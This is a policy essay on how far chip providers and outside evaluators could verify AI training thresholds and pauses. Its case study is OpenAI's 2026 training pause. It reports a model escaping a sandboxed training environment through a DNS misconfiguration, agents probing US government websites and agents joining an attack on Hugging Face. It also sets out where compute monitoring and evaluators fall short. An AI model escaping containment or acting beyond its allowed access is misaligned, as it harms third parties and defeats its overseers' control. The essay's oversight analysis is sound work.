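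The count can also miss work done before the customer arrived. Most of a language model's training has traditionally been pre-training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat the behaviour that scores well. A customer could download a published model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train, then use another 10^24 on reinforcement learning to make it good at hacking. The provider would truthfully attest to only 10^24 operations. A customer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on each problem for longer, which involves no training.

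Scher and Thiergart accept that the size of pre-training is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and that agreements may have to cover later training and inference (running a finished model). The best use of a pre-training threshold may be to decide which models evaluators should test. A provider could help evaluators confirm that they had the right model by checking that the weights they tested had the same hash as the weights in use. But the science of evaluation is still young, so even a test of the right model could miss a dangerous ability.

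OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the detailed, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI says it is still working towards safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A provider could attest that it had received such a document before it released the chips, but it would have no special ability to judge the argument.

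### What providers could have confirmed about OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's models got out of a training environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI then paused frontier training, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). A count of the operations used in training would not have revealed the configuration error.

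Reports differ on when OpenAI paused training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which would have begun on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, dates the decision to halt to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Both dates could be right if OpenAI stopped one run first and the others five days later.

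Five days can matter, because a cluster of 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation would perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations in that time, more than the EU AI Act's threshold. OpenAI rents chips from several companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, and these companies' records could have narrowed down when large training jobs stopped.

| OpenAI's statement | What a provider could have confirmed | What would have stayed open |
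|---|---|---|
| Frontier training stopped | When large training jobs ended on its chips | Which models those jobs were training, and what ran elsewhere |
| Internal use of frontier models stopped | Changes in chip use | Which model was running |
| Agents tested the defences | Heavy use of chips | Whether the work was really testing |
| Training resumed without live internet access | The volume of outside traffic | Whether a small leak remained |

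Chip use may not have fallen much during OpenAI's pause in training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI used a vast amount of computing to run AI agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses. These agents ran on OpenAI's most cyber-capable models. To a provider, their work might have looked much like serving customers. It might also have been hard to distinguish from parts of reinforcement learning, since a model in training spends time generating attempts at tasks. To tell these activities apart, a provider would have needed detailed readings from the chips, and it would probably have needed OpenAI's consent to publish anything.

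A pause is even harder to verify when it covers only some training. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* said that smaller training and testing continued and that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". A provider that saw training under way in August would therefore not have had proof that OpenAI had broken its promise. To check, it would have needed to know which model was being trained and whether OpenAI meant to release it. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak.

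Press reports on the September pause rely on OpenAI's own statements and cite no confirmation from a compute provider or outside evaluator. METR and Redwood had finished their pilot review more than a month earlier. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

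An earlier investigation had a similarly limited scope. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took part. METR said in a statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), that the investigation focused mostly on the week of the attack and did not cover earlier incidents from training.

The decision to resume was also OpenAI's own. Its agents had found previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI fixed them before restarting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These bodies may be rigorous, but they are part of the organisation whose work they review.

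### How the calls for a slowdown would check compliance

In 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

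Embedded evaluators would be most useful for checking what a developer did on its own premises and how carefully. They could have confirmed the September pause by reading OpenAI's job logs and talking to its engineers, but they could not have ruled out training by another company or at an undeclared site. Their access is also still in dispute. AI companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, while METR and Redwood expect future reviews to be more transparent than the pilot.

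At a meeting in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe, according to the Associated Press. The agency's account mentions no inspections, chip registries or limits on training, and Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". If Washington had told Beijing about OpenAI's pause, Chinese officials would have had only the company's statement, passed on by the US government, and no independent way to check it.
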